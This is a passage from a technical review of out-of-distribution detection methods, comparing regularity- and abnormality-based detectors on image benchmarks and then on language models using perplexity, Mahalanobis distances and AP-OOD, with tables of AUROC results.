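Seleznova and colleagues obtained less favourable results. In their tests, projected gradients beat ordinary energy by 2.3 and 6.0 points on the two pretrained networks, but trailed it by 7.7 and 5.8 points on the two trained from scratch. The networks and implementations differ, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result, but an operator can't assume the projection will help.

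GROOD reverses the order. It computes a quantity that resembles a confidence score, then compares it with ID data. The fitting stage averages the features of each class to get C prototypes and adds one prototype for OOD inputs. The method then treats the negative distances from an input's features to all C + 1 prototypes as logits. Let q(x) be the softmax probability of the OOD prototype, p_ood, and suppose the input belongs to a known class. The gradient of the classification loss with respect to p_ood is then

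g(x) = q(x) · (h − p_ood) / ‖h − p_ood‖

The length of the gradient g(x) is the probability that the input is OOD, and its direction shows which side of the OOD prototype the input lies on. The score is the distance from g(x) to the nearest gradient of an ID training image.

To make the OOD prototype without OOD data, ElAraby and colleagues take the features of each ID image at an early layer and average them with those of the class that the network ranks second. They run the mixtures through the remaining layers and average the results. Their CIFAR-10 tests show what each choice contributes:

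| Score | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the OOD prototype | 79.9% | 84.3% |
| Length of the gradient | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| Gradients for class prototypes instead | 89.9% | 92.7% |
| OOD prototype from random noise | 88.1% | 91.7% |
| Full GROOD | 91.2% | 93.8% |

The gradient's length alone, which can be computed without stored ID gradients, accounts for most of GROOD's detection performance. Compared with KNN on ordinary features, GROOD had a higher near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet (78.9% against 71.1%) but a lower one on CIFAR-100 (78.9% against 80.2%).

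A weakness of the formula is that the score stops growing as an input's features move farther out in a fixed direction, whereas a Mahalanobis distance would keep increasing. This happens because the differences between the features' distances to the prototypes level off, which makes g(x) level off too.

Detection also depends heavily on the choice of prototype. When ElAraby and colleagues replaced the synthetic prototype with one built from 100 images of the OOD dataset they were about to test, far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 84.4% to 94.8%. No operator could do this in practice, but the gap shows how much the synthetic prototype leaves undetected.

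### Which placements are disputable?

The table sets out what each method needs before it can score inputs, apart from an ordinary classifier and a threshold.

| Method | What it takes from ID data | Further training | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | Principal directions and α | None | None |
| PCA error with energy | Mean and principal directions | None | None |
| PROTON | Nothing; it uses earlier test images | None | None |
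| DUQ | Class centroids | Whole network, with a new output layer | None |
| DDU | A Gaussian for each class | Whole network, with spectral normalisation | None |
| VOS | The feature distribution of each class | Whole network | Synthetic |
| Outlier Exposure | Nothing for the detector | Whole network | Real |
| Feature separation | Nothing beyond the network's own weights | Whole network | Real |
| Projected gradients | Gradient directions | A small additional network | None |
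| GROOD | Class means and stored gradients | None | Synthetic |

Seleznova and colleagues group DUQ and VOS as prototype-based detectors, which compute a centre for each class and measure how close an input is to the nearest one. That description makes them regularity-based. Seleznova and colleagues add that such methods can also be viewed as hybrids, because they often add regularisation, such as terms that shape energy or constrain uncertainty, to separate ID and OOD scores.

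The argument applies better to VOS than to DUQ. VOS trains an uncertainty score to react to outliers, so the score is clearly a signal of abnormal behaviour. DUQ's gradient penalty is meant to keep distances between features meaningful, which supports the regularity assumption but adds no separate signal. Because DUQ scores inputs by their distance to a centroid, it could reasonably count as a regularity-based method that needs special training.

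Seleznova and colleagues list Guan and co-authors' detector and projected gradients as regularity-based, which raises a similar problem. Guan and co-authors' detector multiplies a reconstruction error by energy, so it could be called a hybrid as reasonably as ViM. Projected gradients take their directions from ID data, but with MSP or energy as the final score, no step measures how far an input lies from that data, as with DICE. With KNN as the final score, they would make a regularity-based detector.

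GROOD is also on their regularity-based list, which fits its final step of measuring the distance to the nearest ID example. ElAraby and colleagues, who proposed GROOD, describe it as detecting OOD inputs through "abnormal gradient sensitivity". Both descriptions are accurate, because GROOD stores ID gradients but compares them in a space that depends on a guess about where OOD inputs lie, and more ID images won't correct a poor guess.

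## Which family detects better, and under what conditions?

Seleznova and colleagues argue that which family detects better depends on how the classifier acquired its features. In their view, regularity-based methods do best with a network pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned on the ID data, while abnormality-based methods do best with a network trained on the ID data alone. They tested this with pairs of networks, one of each kind.

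### The paired test

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments paired a ResNetV2-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet comes, with a ResNet-34 trained only on CIFAR. The ImageNet experiments paired a ResNetV2-101 pretrained on ImageNet-21k with a ResNetV2-50 trained only on ImageNet. The paper describes the two networks in each pair as similar in architecture and ID accuracy.

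The table gives average AUROCs over six OOD test sets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet. Each cell lists the pretrained network first. GradOrth finds the main directions of ID features and evaluates an input's loss gradient against them.

| Detector | Family | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Regularity | 98.4% / 90.4% | 90.7% / 83.7% | 74.7% / 43.6% |
| KNN | Regularity | 98.9% / 94.1% | 92.2% / 83.9% | 73.0% / 61.3% |
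| Guan and co-authors' PCA | Regularity | 91.0% / 92.6% | 92.6% / 85.6% | 74.9% / 87.4% |
| GradOrth | Regularity | 79.7% / 92.0% | 92.9% / 85.5% | 66.1% / 90.3% |
| MSP | Abnormality | 86.2% / 90.6% | 82.1% / 82.1% | 61.7% / 71.5% |
| Energy | Abnormality | 78.0% / 90.9% | 85.5% / 84.3% | 67.6% / 83.9% |
| DICE | Abnormality | 34.7% / 88.7% | 93.2% / 82.8% | 70.6% / 91.7% |
| GAIA-A | Abnormality | 94.0% / 96.2% | 81.3% / 85.8% | 47.4% / 87.8% |
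| GAIA-Z | Abnormality | 73.5% / 97.1% | 64.0% / 88.6% | 68.7% / 72.7% |

The best method on each network fits the claim. A regularity-based method had the highest AUROC on all three pretrained networks, and an abnormality-based method had the highest on the other three (GAIA-Z on both CIFAR networks and DICE on the ImageNet network).

The gap between two detectors on the same network is better evidence than either score alone, because anything that makes a network hard for every detector largely cancels out. Mahalanobis led energy by 20.5, 5.2 and 7.1 points on the three pretrained networks. On the networks paired with them, it trailed by about half a point on each CIFAR dataset and by 40.3 points on ImageNet. The gap therefore moved in the predicted direction in every pair. With only three pairs, though, that would happen one time in eight even if pretraining had no bearing on the gap.

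Results are mixed for the stronger claim that pretraining improves regularity-based detection and worsens abnormality-based detection. On CIFAR-100, MSP stayed the same with pretraining, while energy gained about a point and its FPR95 improved from 65.9% to 58.4%. DICE gained more than ten points on CIFAR-100 but lost more than fifty on CIFAR-10.

A count of the baselines suggests that the dataset and the particular networks mattered at least as much as the family. The count covers fourteen baselines, eight abnormality-based and six regularity-based. Twelve did at least as well with the pretrained network on CIFAR-100, and twelve did better with the other network on ImageNet. The exceptions, which were the two versions of GAIA on CIFAR-100 and Mahalanobis and KNN on ImageNet, do fit the claim. The count excludes CoRP because its results for the two pretrained CIFAR networks are almost identical,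 figure by figure, which suggests a copying error in one of the tables.

GradPCA's ImageNet results go against the stronger claim, since it reached 82.1% with the pretrained network and 90.2% without pretraining. It still ranked high in both cases. It also had the highest average over all six networks, which supports Seleznova and colleagues' claim that GradPCA is consistent, but not their claim about how pretraining affects its family of detectors.

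Two statements in the paper also conflict with its results. One describes the pretrained ImageNet network as harder for all detectors, although Mahalanobis and KNN did better on it. The other recommends regularity-based methods for "lower-quality or non-pretrained regimes", which is the opposite of the finding stated just before it. This is probably a slip, but a reader who takes only the practical advice could choose the wrong family.

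### Which OOD images produced the averages?

The ImageNet averages combine very different results. SUN in this table is a collection of scene photographs, like Places.

| OOD data | Mahalanobis, pretrained | KNN, pretrained | Energy, pretrained | Mahalanobis, not pretrained | KNN, not pretrained | Energy, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 56.8% | 56.3% | 61.0% | 30.6% | 51.0% | 78.9% |
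| SUN | 57.6% | 57.2% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 51.8% | 81.3% |
| iNaturalist | 92.1% | 90.9% | 87.2% | 23.3% | 48.8% | 94.4% |
| Textures | 92.5% | 89.8% | 58.9% | 91.9% | 93.6% | 80.8% |

On the pretrained network, Mahalanobis and KNN beat energy on average only because of Textures. Without that dataset, energy averages 70.5%, ahead of Mahalanobis at 68.8% and KNN at 68.1%. GradPCA, which is regularity-based, still leads without Textures, averaging 80.6% against 74.9% for DICE, the best abnormality-based detector.

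The Mahalanobis average of 43.6% on the other network, slightly worse than guessing, is also misleading because it combines very different results. The detector did well on textures but ranked plants and scenes as more familiar than ID images most of the time. Such consistent misranking suggests a systematic problem with the distance. One possible cause is uneven feature lengths, which Müller and Hein corrected in Mahalanobis++.

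Known objects in the OOD images complicate the comparison further. Seleznova and colleagues chose the Places, SUN and iNaturalist subsets because their creators had tried to minimise overlap with ImageNet's classes. Yet when Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected samples while building NINCO, they found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the Places images. If a detector scored those images like ordinary ID images and separated the rest perfectly, its AUROC would be

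0.405 × 100% + 0.595 × 50% ≈ 70%

DICE reached an AUROC of 89.2% on Places with the network trained only on ImageNet. To do so, it must have scored many pictures of known objects lower than typical ID images. It may have been reacting to the kind of photograph, such as a wide view of a landscape, rather than to a new class. A higher AUROC on Places therefore does not always mean better new-class detection, and the same caution applies to energy's 78.9%.

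### What else differed between the networks?

The networks in each pair differed in more than pretraining. On CIFAR, the ResNetV2-50 has 2,048 penultimate-layer features and the ResNet-34 has 512, so the distance-based detectors worked in spaces with very different numbers of dimensions. The ImageNet networks differed in depth. Seleznova and colleagues also had to convert the ResNet-34s between software frameworks, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78% to 72%, and they restored it with ten more passes of fine-tuning. A cleaner test would train one architecture several times with pretraining and several times without.

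The detectors also had different amounts of ID data on ImageNet. This may have worsened KNN's results in particular, although KNN stored the same number of images for both networks.

Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities that abnormality-based methods look for, but they don't measure this. The earlier two-feature example could explain half of their claim. A network that learns only to separate the two classes doesn't need to represent the second feature, x2. If pretraining makes the network represent it, a distance detector can flag the input (1.5, 6). The logits may still depend only on x1, so confidence wouldn't change. This would fit CIFAR-100, where Mahalanobis gained seven points and MSP stayed at 82.1%. It doesn't explain why energy lost 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet.

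Pretraining data may also contain the classes that a test treats as unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* provides evidence that this affects detection results. It tests MSP on 54 ImageNet classifiers, covering nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining. AUROC rose roughly in line with accuracy among the weaker classifiers but varied more among those with an accuracy of about 75% or higher. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky assembled from ImageNet-21k images, AUROC was much higher for the best networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k than for other networks with nearly the same accuracy. The networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k had probably already learned about the supposedly new classes.

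That result also contradicts a general rule that pretraining harms confidence scores. In Seleznova and colleagues' ImageNet pair, MSP fell from 71.5% to 61.7% with pretraining on the same collection. The two studies used different networks and mostly different OOD images, and neither establishes why their results disagree.

The type of pretraining seems to matter too, and the best detector may differ from one pretrained network to another. In the same 2025 study, MSP had an FPR95 on Textures of 58.6% with a standard ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. With the same architecture, it was 65.7% after CLIP's training on images and captions, and 53.1% after DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. Lu and colleagues also describe MOOD and MOODv2, two detectors whose networks learn by filling in hidden parts of images, and say this training has significant advantages for learning how ID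 data are distributed.

### Do rankings hold in other tests?

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) had already found in *No True State-of-the-Art?* that the ranking of detectors changes from one dataset to another. They compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and none was inherently better than the others. In simple artificial datasets, the best detector depended on the structure of both the ID and the OOD data.

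The two-feature example can illustrate how this happens. Confidence beat distance by 100% to about 72% when all the OOD inputs lay at (0, 0), and lost by 50% to almost 100% when they all lay at (1.5, 6). Now suppose a share p of them lies at (0, 0) and the rest at (1.5, 6). AUROC averages over OOD inputs, so the two detectors score approximately

confidence: 50% + 50p percentage points

distance: 100% − 28p percentage points

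The two detectors tie when p is about 0.64. Confidence does better when more of the inputs are ambiguous than that, and distance does better when fewer are. Changing p doesn't change the classifier or the ID data, so an operator who has only ID data can't tell which detector will do better.

Tajwar and colleagues also found that a method that beats another on a given pair of datasets may lose to it when ID examples are scarce. For that situation they proposed pairwise OOD detection (POD), a distance-based method that uses a Siamese network, which processes two inputs with the same weights to compare them. POD improved on Mahalanobis in that setting, and it avoids estimating a covariance matrix, which takes many examples to do well. So a small sample can harm some regularity-based methods much more than others. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that OOD detection may be too broad a problem and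 that researchers should look for more specific structure in it.

Seleznova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Szyc and co-authors, which found that performance can also vary significantly with random seeds, dataset splits and minor details of an architecture. In Seleznova and colleagues' own experiments, GradPCA's AUROC differed by up to 3.6 points across ten CIFAR-10 networks that were identical except for the seed. On the CIFAR-100 network without pretraining, MSP, DICE, Mahalanobis, KNN and energy all scored between 82.1% and 84.3%. If their scores vary with the seed as much as GradPCA's, retraining the network could put these five detectors in almost any order. The paper's error of ±0.05 points for KNN doesn't rule this out, because it reflects only which training images the detector stored.

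Zhang and colleagues tried to make comparisons fairer with OpenOOD v1.5, which tests detectors under common conditions and reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. It predates GradPCA and Mahalanobis++, so its rankings are now mainly of historical interest, but the separation of near from far remains useful. On near-OOD images, MSP and energy both beat KNN by about five AUROC points for ImageNet, and the three scored nearly the same for CIFAR-100. These results do not support the idea that measuring distance from ID data helps most with closely related classes.

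The paired test provides little evidence about near-OOD detection because nearly all of its OOD sets are far-OOD, such as house numbers, scenes and textures. Seleznova and colleagues ran one near-OOD test, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, and describe GradPCA's performance as slightly lower there. The advice to use regularity-based methods with pretrained networks therefore applies mainly to inputs that look clearly different from ID data.

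Using test images without in-distribution objects removes one source of error, but results still depend on the classifier. On NINCO, which excludes ImageNet objects, the original Mahalanobis detector did far better with one accurate classifier than with another.

### An objection to both families

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that these inconsistencies have a common cause. A distance in feature space measures whether an input produces unusual features, and a confidence score measures whether the network's output clearly favors one known class. Either can give the wrong answer about whether the input comes from a different distribution, which is what an operator wants to know.

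The argument against feature-based detectors is that a classifier may not learn the features needed to distinguish OOD inputs from its training classes. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When it was given dogs as OOD inputs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because nothing in the training had required the network to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%.

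The ImageNet tests are stronger evidence, because a three-class network is an easy target for criticism. For two ResNets and two vision transformers, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features, using examples of both, an advantage no ordinary detector has. Even this "oracle" couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. The paper treats 100% minus the oracle's AUROC as the irreducible error of any feature-based method.

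A linear test is not enough to call the error "irreducible". Suppose ID features form a round cluster centred on the origin and OOD features lie evenly on a wide circle around it. Every linear score has an AUROC of 50%, while distance from the centre separates the two groups almost perfectly. Real features may not look like this, and a linear classifier with hundreds of features can be powerful, but its failure is evidence that the groups overlap rather than proof. The error also depends on the network, and another network's features may separate the same images.

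The other problem with features is that many of them don't help distinguish ID from OOD data. To measure the effect of this, the researchers ran PCA on ID and OOD features together, kept whichever of 32, 64, 128 or 256 components gave the best result, and computed Mahalanobis distances from those alone. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. With the vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between Mahalanobis and the oracle.

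Which components were useful depended on the OOD data. For a ViT-S/16, the 32 components chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. An operator therefore can't choose the right components without knowing which OOD inputs will arrive. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using ID data, but they brought little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD with the vision transformers.

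This experiment separates two limits on regularity-based detection. The first is overlap, which better features can reduce, and pretraining may supply those features. The second is that even with good features, a designer has to choose a distance and cannot tell from ID data which directions matter for OOD inputs. Seleznova and colleagues' requirement of a "suitable" feature space obscures the need to choose a distance.

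### Uncertainty about the class

Confidence scores depend on the same features, so they also fail when ID and OOD features coincide. They can fail in two other ways, shown by the inputs (0, 0) and (1.5, 6) in the two-feature example.

Many ImageNet photographs are ambiguous because they show objects from several classes, and a good classifier should divide its probability among those classes. In a test that used human annotations to find such images, confidence scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Although the ambiguous images are ID, their scores resemble those of unfamiliar images.

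How serious this error is depends on the operator's goal. Sending an ambiguous photograph to a person could be sensible if the goal is to catch predictions that may be wrong, but it is a false alarm if the goal is to find new classes. The experiment therefore counts more against using confidence to detect new classes than against using it to detect failures.

An OOD image can also receive a confident label. A small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks gave dogs almost the same confidence as real trucks. ImageNet classifiers had a similar problem with the "striped" images in Textures, where the logit-based scores did about as well as guessing. Across 14 ImageNet networks and three OOD datasets, the FPR95 of MSP averaged 66.5%. The averages for energy, the largest logit and entropy were also above 60%, so changing the score formula made little difference.

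### Which remedies help?

Combining the families makes sense if they fail on different inputs. Summing normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores improved detection of Textures with some networks, but had no clear advantage over the separate scores on iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. ViM, another combined score, was also inconsistent. In the OpenOOD results, it likewise helped with far-OOD images but often did worse than energy on near-OOD ones. No combination of the two scores can separate images whose features, and therefore logits, are the same.

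Larger models and more training data improved detection further, but slowly. The largest of the twelve networks compared was ViT-G/14, a vision transformer trained with DINOv2, a successor to DINO. Even its features had an oracle error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six ordinary detectors performed well below the oracle, and choosing the most useful components for Mahalanobis made up much of the difference. These results are compatible with a benefit from pretraining, but they weaken the expectation that scale alone will make the choice of detector unimportant.

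Training on outliers can harm a classifier in ways that detection benchmarks don't measure. With CIFAR-10 as ID and images from 597 Tiny ImageNet classes as outliers, Outlier Exposure improved a ResNet-18's detection on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. But it reduced the network's accuracy on known classes under covariate shift by more than 10%. The shifted images included some with noise, blur or altered weather, and pictures of the same classes from other collections. A network that learns to be uncertain about a wide range of unfamiliar images may also become uncertain about unusual pictures of things it should recognise. An operator who needs the classifier to handle such pictures should measure both effects.

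An explicit class for unfamiliar inputs can also miss those that look more like a known class than like its OOD examples. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an OOD class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Such a class can work if its examples represent what the system will encounter, but in driving, for instance, the unexpected objects may be different each time.

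Another proposal is to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having limited data. Deep ensembles estimate it by training several networks and comparing their predictions. If H is entropy, the decomposition is

H(average prediction) = average H(each prediction) + epistemic uncertainty

The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, which reflects ambiguity in the data. Suppose one network gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives them (0.1, 0.9). The average prediction, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.69, while each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.33. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference, 0.37 after rounding. If both networks predict (0.5, 0.5), the total is again 0.69 but the epistemic part is zero. This measure can therefore distinguish an ambiguous input, on which the networks agree, from one on which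 they disagree.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects to using epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs, because this uncertainty disappears as ID data accumulate, even though OOD inputs can still occur. In one experiment, the researchers estimated the uncertainty in a last layer trained to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single deterministic network.

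The objection holds when ID data eventually determine every relevant weight. In the two-feature example, x2 varies among ID inputs, so enough data would show that its weight should be zero. All plausible networks would then give the same output for (1.5, 6), however unfamiliar that input is. But if x2 were always zero in the ID data, no amount of ID data could determine its weight. Plausible networks would still give different outputs for (1.5, 6), and epistemic uncertainty could still flag it.

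### Would a better density model solve the problem?

A better model of ID density can be a worse detector. One experiment started with the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis, fitted to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, and gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The model fit the ID data less and less well, but it steadily improved at detecting ImageNet-OOD. In another test, flow-based density models that assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion transformer, a more modern image generator, did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately, even though it had trained only on ImageNet.

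A density can contain distinctions that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose the ID data are half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 equally common dog breeds and ten equally common cat breeds. A model that captures the frequency of each breed gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so dogs look more unusual than cats. If the aim is to detect other animals, the model should ignore breeds. Someone has to decide how much detail is relevant, because the ID data alone don't determine it.

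The paper proposes that a detector should instead estimate the probability that an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, this requires comparing two densities:

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

A one-dimensional example in the paper shows how this differs from modelling p(x). ID and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. A detector that uses the true ID density flags inputs far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 85.5%. One that uses a normal distribution with a mean extremely far to the left flags larger values of x, and its AUROC is 92.1%. The second model fits the ID data very poorly but ranks inputs in the best order for this OOD distribution.

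That advantage disappears if the OOD inputs move. When their mean is −2, the badly fitting model has an AUROC of 7.9%, while the true ID density still has 85.5%. The example is therefore also a reason to prefer an accurate ID model when nobody knows where OOD inputs will lie. Estimating the ratio requires knowing p(x | OOD), which the operator usually doesn't know.

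## Does the distinction carry over to language models?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies a softmax, so each step is a classification like those in earlier sections. A 200-token answer involves 200 classifications, which a detector has to reduce to one score. The classes also no longer determine which inputs are familiar. Tokens such as "the" appear in both recipes and legal contracts, so an unfamiliar document rarely contains a new class.

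### Perplexity can belong to either family

The simplest score for a whole text is perplexity. If the model gives the T tokens of a text the probabilities p_1 to p_T, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p_t)

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give a perplexity of 2.83, as if the model were choosing among about three equally likely tokens at each step. Repeating the pattern over eight tokens reduces the text's total probability from 1/64 to 1/4,096 but leaves the perplexity unchanged, so perplexity doesn't penalise a text for its length.

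A detector can compute perplexity on a language model's input or on its output. If the model is fine-tuned on ID texts, its perplexity on a new input is a density estimate. Flagging inputs with high perplexity is then regularity-based, and the fine-tuning is the fitting stage. Perplexity on the model's own output measures how much probability the model gave the words it generated. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compares output perplexity to MSP, and by that comparison it is abnormality-based.

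### Unfamiliar to what?

A general-purpose language model has no list of classes to define ID, and outside users rarely have its training data. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) add in *AP-OOD* that the training data are so broad that it is hard to find texts outside them. Training also has several phases, so it isn't clear which phase's data should count as ID.

An operator can still fit a regularity-based detector to a chosen reference set. For example, a bank might fit one to 20,000 customer questions. The detector would flag a request for a sonnet, even though the language model could write one. It would accept a question about an account the bank launched last week because the wording resembles other questions about accounts, even though the model's training data contained nothing about the new account. The detector measures how much a prompt differs from the reference set, which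 may have little to do with what the model learned.

Regularity-based detection can work without the language model's hidden states, the vectors that the model computes for each token. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses three separate text encoders to detect harmful prompts. Its reference set has about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections and no harmful ones. The detector measures how each prompt relates to its nearest neighbours and fits a density model to the measurements for safe prompts. Some measurements depend on the other prompts in the test set, so a prompt's score can change when those prompts change.

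In tests by Ganguly and colleagues, their detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts when set to catch 95% of the texts in OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets. The best competing detector wrongly flagged 75.2%. But the safe prompts were mostly instructions to an assistant, so a detector could separate them from tweets by style alone. Ganguly and colleagues also argue that adversarial prompts are OOD by definition because they must deviate from natural language, but a harmful request can be written in ordinary language. For example, someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix may be planning to hurt someone or trying to clean a bathroom safely.

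### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared the two approaches directly. They divide a text's features into semantic features, which help predict its label, and background features, which don't. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. If the two kinds are independent and the background is the same for every label, then

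p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_s(x) | y) · p(y)

where φ_s(x) stands for the semantic features. The background features cancel out, like x2 in the two-feature example, so even a perfectly trained classifier's confidence can't respond to them.

A density estimate includes both semantic and background features, so ordinary variation in the background can hide a semantic change. Suppose a text has 40 semantic and 160 background features, all independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The squared distance from the mean has a standard deviation of 20 over all 200 features and about 9 over the semantic ones alone. A semantic change that adds 20 to the squared distance is therefore one standard deviation of the total but more than two of the semantic part.

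Arora and colleagues built the confidence detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a text network with 110 million parameters, to classify the ID data, and they scored inputs with MSP. For the density detector, they fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, on the same texts and scored inputs by its perplexity. They tested 14 pairs of English datasets, 12 with mainly background shift and two with semantic shift. In the table, MNLI and RTE are collections of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first.

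| ID data | OOD data | Shift | Perplexity AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, five most frequent categories | News, 36 other categories | Semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia, four classes | DBPedia, the other classes | Semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | Background | 77.9% | 67.1% |
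| MNLI | RTE | Background | 68.0% | 76.5% |
| Average of 12 pairs | | Background | 87.9% | 67.4% |

Perplexity did better than MSP on every background pair except MNLI and RTE, and MSP did better on both semantic pairs. Two pairs are weak evidence for the second result, and the detectors used different networks. The models are also tiny by current standards, so the figures are out of date, though the argument about cancelled features doesn't depend on model size. When Arora and colleagues retested one background pair with networks about three times larger, MSP came closer to perplexity. They suggest that the larger classifier had learned some background features.

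Most image researchers would classify background shift as covariate shift and count the inputs as ID. The SST-2 classifier labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of film reviews, so flagging the Yelp reviews would discard mostly correct answers. But on another pair of datasets, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.9%, and a warning would have been useful.

Input perplexity also has a weakness similar to that of image density models, which assign high likelihoods to house numbers. When the phrase "and true is true" was added five times to every OOD example, perplexity had an AUROC of 19.6%, because repetition is easy for a language model to predict. MSP did little better than guessing, at 51.6%.

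### Distances between generated texts

Ren and colleagues studied models that generate text from an input, such as a summary from an article. They averaged the hidden states over the input tokens to get one vector, and over the output tokens to get another. There are no classes, so they fitted one Gaussian to the input vectors and another to the output vectors, and measured the Mahalanobis distance to each.

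Their version of relative Mahalanobis fits the second Gaussian to a broad collection of web text instead of ID data, so it uses extra information about what OOD inputs might look like.

The summariser was PEGASUS, a pretrained model that they fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC articles with short summaries. The table gives AUROCs.

| OOD texts | Output perplexity | Mahalanobis, input | Relative, input | Mahalanobis, output | Relative, output |
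|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 65.1% | 82.8% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Newsroom articles | 66.5% | 79.9% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Reddit stories | 90.9% | 97.4% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| SAMSum dialogues | 85.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

Perplexity usually ranked CNN and Daily Mail articles as more familiar than BBC articles. Ren and colleagues observed that the model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". This may partly explain the ranking, because a stock phrase can have low perplexity however badly it fits the article.

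In translation, relative Mahalanobis distance on the input had AUROCs of about 80% to 97% on eight of nine OOD sets. On the ninth, legal texts, its AUROC was 38.9%, and no other score did much better than guessing. Nearly half the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in the training data, so these texts may have been closer to the training data than the OOD label implies.

Hofmann and colleagues returned to these tasks in 2026 and found a problem with averaging a text's hidden states. Suppose every ID text has two tokens with hidden states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every OOD text has two with (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate ID texts from OOD texts.

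The detector AP-OOD learns directions w and gives each token z a weight proportional to exp(β w · z), where β controls how uneven the weights are. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the ID tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with w. The first token gets 98% of the weight, so the weighted average is 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a dot product of 0, so their average is 0 and the two texts are now easy to tell apart. AP-OOD learns its directions by gradient descent on 100,000 ID texts while the language model stays fixed, so fitting it is training in the ordinary sense, though of a much smaller model.

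The table gives averages over four OOD sets for summarisation and eight for translation.

| Detector | What it reads | Summarisation AUROC | Summarisation FPR95 | Translation AUROC | Translation FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Output probabilities | 63.8% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 77.1% |
| Entropy | Output probabilities | 79.3% | 56.3% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Mahalanobis | Output hidden states | 86.0% | 41.5% | 71.5% | 84.3% |
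| KNN | Output hidden states | 88.5% | 39.0% | 74.4% | 81.1% |
| AP-OOD | Output hidden states | 96.4% | 16.3% | 77.4% | 70.4% |
| AP-OOD | Input hidden states | 98.9% | 4.7% | 74.8% | 75.3% |

Distances clearly beat perplexity in summarisation but not in translation. In translation, perplexity had a lower FPR95 than KNN and Mahalanobis distances, and its AUROC fell between theirs. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. An article has many good summaries, so a summary can have high perplexity even when the article resembles the training data, while a source sentence has fewer good translations.

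However, the two studies got opposite results for perplexity in translation. Its AUROC on computing texts was 34.3% for Ren and colleagues and 91.3% for Hofmann and colleagues, and on subtitles it was 35.9% and 91.3%. Both groups trained the same architecture on the same corpus, but Ren and colleagues trained for 20 times as many steps and used a different optimiser. It isn't clear which difference reversed the ranking. An operator who relied on output perplexity would need OOD examples to check whether high or low values indicate an OOD input, as with ReAct on one of the CIFAR-100 networks.

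The performance of distance scores also varied between the studies. Mahalanobis distance on the output detected CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 94.4% in the first study and 62.7% in the second. Ren and colleagues fitted the Gaussian to summaries written by people, while Hofmann and colleagues describe using representations that the model generated. If this caused the difference, the choice of reference set mattered more than the choice of distance.

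### An uncertain answer is not an unfamiliar question

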